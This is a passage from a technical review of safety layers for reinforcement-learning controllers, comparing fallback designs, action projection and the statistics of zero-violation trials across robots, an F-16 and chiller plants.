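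The second machine is a rover whose three state variables describe its position and heading. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator steers it along a 20-metre corridor using three laser distance readings. The setup has no Lyapunov function. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the fallback limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person restarts it. The group set the obstacle distances that trigger these actions by experiment because the wheels slip on the floor.

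The learned policy never commands more than 1 m/s, so the speed limits have no effect in normal driving. In a normal run, the rover finished the course without stopping. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's output, the speed limits took effect and the rover still finished the course. Each of these results also comes from a single run. But since this fallback can only slow or stop the rover, the learned policy must have done the navigating.

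### Robots on real ground

In 2026, Jäger and colleagues tested a path-tracking robot with only two state variables, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. Its urban trial provides little evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because the network had learned by imitation.

In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) let a policy learn on a real four-legged robot. They object that earlier Simplex designs assume the fallback is safe even though its model may be badly wrong, for example in freezing rain. Their fallback updates its physics-based controller while the robot is operating. The learner controls the robot inside a shrunken copy of the permitted set, and the fallback takes over at the edge of this smaller set, which leaves it time to respond.

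The learner also trains on data from the fallback controller. Each controller's data are stored separately, and the fallback's share of each training batch grows with V = sᵀPs, where V < 1 is the largest ellipsoid inside the permitted set. In the simplest setting, a batch of five samples drawn when V = 0.4 contains two from the fallback and three from the learner. Sampling this way gives more weight to near misses, which are rare in ordinary data.

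The table lists the cases with enough detail to compare.

| System | State variables | Fallback | When it acted | Violations | Against the fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chiller plants (Luo and colleagues) | 50 measurements | Trane's rule-based controller | No count given | About as often as the fallback | 9% and 13% less energy |
| F-16 with a human pilot (Singletary and colleagues) | 8 | Level turn, designed by the group | Repeatedly, by mixing commands | Load limits, by fractions of a g | Not compared |
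| Furuta pendulum (Nesti and colleagues) | 4 | The group's linear controller | Once in the run shown | None shown | Not compared |
| Corridor rover (Nesti and colleagues) | 3 | The group's speed limits and emergency stop | No stop in the normal run, one after the box | None shown | Fallback cannot navigate |
| Robot on an urban route (Jäger and colleagues) | 2 | Two path-following controllers from the group | Three times in three runs | None | Not compared |

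### Replacement, projection and penalties

A safety layer can replace an unsafe action with one from a fallback controller, as Simplex controllers do, or project it onto the nearest safe action, as in Chow and colleagues' method. Action masking instead removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses.

Suppose that in the running example the state is 0.6, the recoverable region ends at 0.707 and the learner proposes u = 0.2. Replacement applies u = 0, which moves the state to 0.516. Projection applies u = 0.191, which moves it to the edge of the region. If an unmodelled disturbance adds 0.01, the state is still well inside the region under replacement, but under projection it reaches 0.717, from which this fallback cannot recover.

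In a 2022 benchmark, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* found that replacement performed better than projection or masking. It suggests projecting to a point some distance inside the safe set, which would avoid the problem in the example. Masking had mainly been used in games and grid worlds with a limited list of actions.

Penalties and Lagrangian training change the learner's objective but do not block any action. In the 2021 comparison by Sikchi and colleagues, action projection exceeded the cost limit almost as often as a Lagrangian penalty did. That projection relied on a learned estimate of cost, whereas provably safe methods require a verified set of safe actions. The two benchmarks therefore cannot be combined into one ranking, and projection's poor result in 2021 may be due to the learned estimate. Penalties can also complement a safety layer, as they did in Phan and colleagues'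 pendulum tests.

### What zero violations can prove

If trials are independent and each ends in a violation with probability p, the probability of no violations in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After n trials without a violation, we can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate below 0.1% at this confidence takes about 3,000 trials with no violations, or about 4,700 with one.

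The path-tracking robot had no violations in 70 interventions when it predicted 0.75 seconds ahead, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate at about 4%. The F-16 had no violations at 14 test points, so its bound is 19%, or 21% by the rule-of-three approximation (3/n). The urban route had no violations either, but with only three runs the bound is 63%.

In 10,000 timing measurements on the pendulum, the network's slowest response took 3.976 milliseconds, just within the control period of 4 milliseconds. By the same calculation, the network could still miss this deadline 3 times in 10,000, or about once every 13 seconds at 250 responses a second. Nesti and colleagues therefore had the monitor also check that the network's output is fresh.

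These bounds hold only for independent trials under the tested conditions. The robot's 70 interventions took place on three circular tracks, and its 81,749 control decisions are not independent, since successive decisions are almost identical. Trials are also weaker evidence if designers use them to tune the system. Jäger and colleagues tried four prediction lengths on the robot, and the more settings a group tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck.

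### Who deserves the credit

A safe result may be due almost entirely to the fallback, as it was on the square-cornered track in the 2025 path-tracking tests. In the 2026 trials, one recovery on the tightest circle lasted 62.6 seconds. During one F-16 test, the fallback had nearly all the control for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to turn into forbidden airspace. A safety system should take over in such cases, but the safe result is not evidence that the controller it overrides is safe.

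The opposite problem arises when the fallback never acts. The rover's normal run without a stop is evidence that the learned policy can follow a corridor, but it did not test the emergency stop. To judge both controllers, readers need to know how much of the time the fallback acted and how well it performs alone. Of these, the cooling study reports only how well the fallback performs alone, and the urban robot trial reports only how much of the time it acted.

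### Assumptions that the tests leave alone

Most of the deliberate faults in these trials were in the untrusted controller. Jäger and colleagues reversed its steering, Nesti and colleagues doubled its speed, Cofer describes a defective network, and the F-16 pilot flew at the limits on purpose. Such tests can reveal programming errors, but they do not test the proofs' assumptions about the model, the sensors and the fallback, because the proofs already allow the untrusted controller to do anything.

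The results were often worse when those assumptions did not hold. The robot's one-step test failed under wheel slip and motor delay, and Tsai and colleagues' simulated drone failed under sensor delay. The F-16's model leaves out wind and does not describe how airspeed changes, yet the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

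While the learned controller was running the chiller plants, equipment became dirty, sensors drifted and engineers revised the software that carried out its commands, so Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day. The controller also learned to correct for a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one, so the controller set that chiller to 47°F to obtain water at the limit of 45°F. This correction assumed that the main thermometer was accurate; if it was the one that had drifted, the water was too warm and the records would show no violation.

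### Systems with no model or no trusted controller

Most of the hardware trials backed by a proof involve a few state variables that sensors measure directly, and a simple manoeuvre that restores safety. According to Kushwaha and Biron, the main barrier to wider use is systems with many state variables or with states that sensors can measure only in part. None of these trials involved a car in traffic, a chemical plant or a medical device such as the artificial pancreas that Phan and colleagues simulated.

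Designers have used weaker protection when they had no state equation for the danger. Luo and colleagues had no simulator of the chiller plants and relied on predictions learned from data. Nesti and colleagues could not write equations for every obstacle a rover might meet, so they measured braking distances. Neither system has a Lyapunov function or a proven recoverable region.

Some recent methods learn the fallback too, so they don't need a trusted controller. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a learned critic rates each proposed action. If the rating is too low, the filter searches for a similar action with an acceptable rating. If it finds none, a learned fallback takes over.

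*FAITH* (2026) trains a filter for systems with many state variables, using a critic that estimates safety but does not certify it. When someone pushes the robot towards a forbidden region, it tries to stay upright and outside the region. If the push is too hard, it falls away from the region and protects its head and hands. Leaving the fallback's experience out of the training data lowered safety to 98% in one environment and 84% in another, probably because the critic then had to evaluate actions poorly covered by its training data.

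*SafeExplorer* (2026) reduced a four-legged robot's falls during training, but only in simulation. It needs a safe region designed by hand, and its recovery controller can fail. According to the paper, a real robot would also need measures such as emergency stops, human supervision and formal validation.
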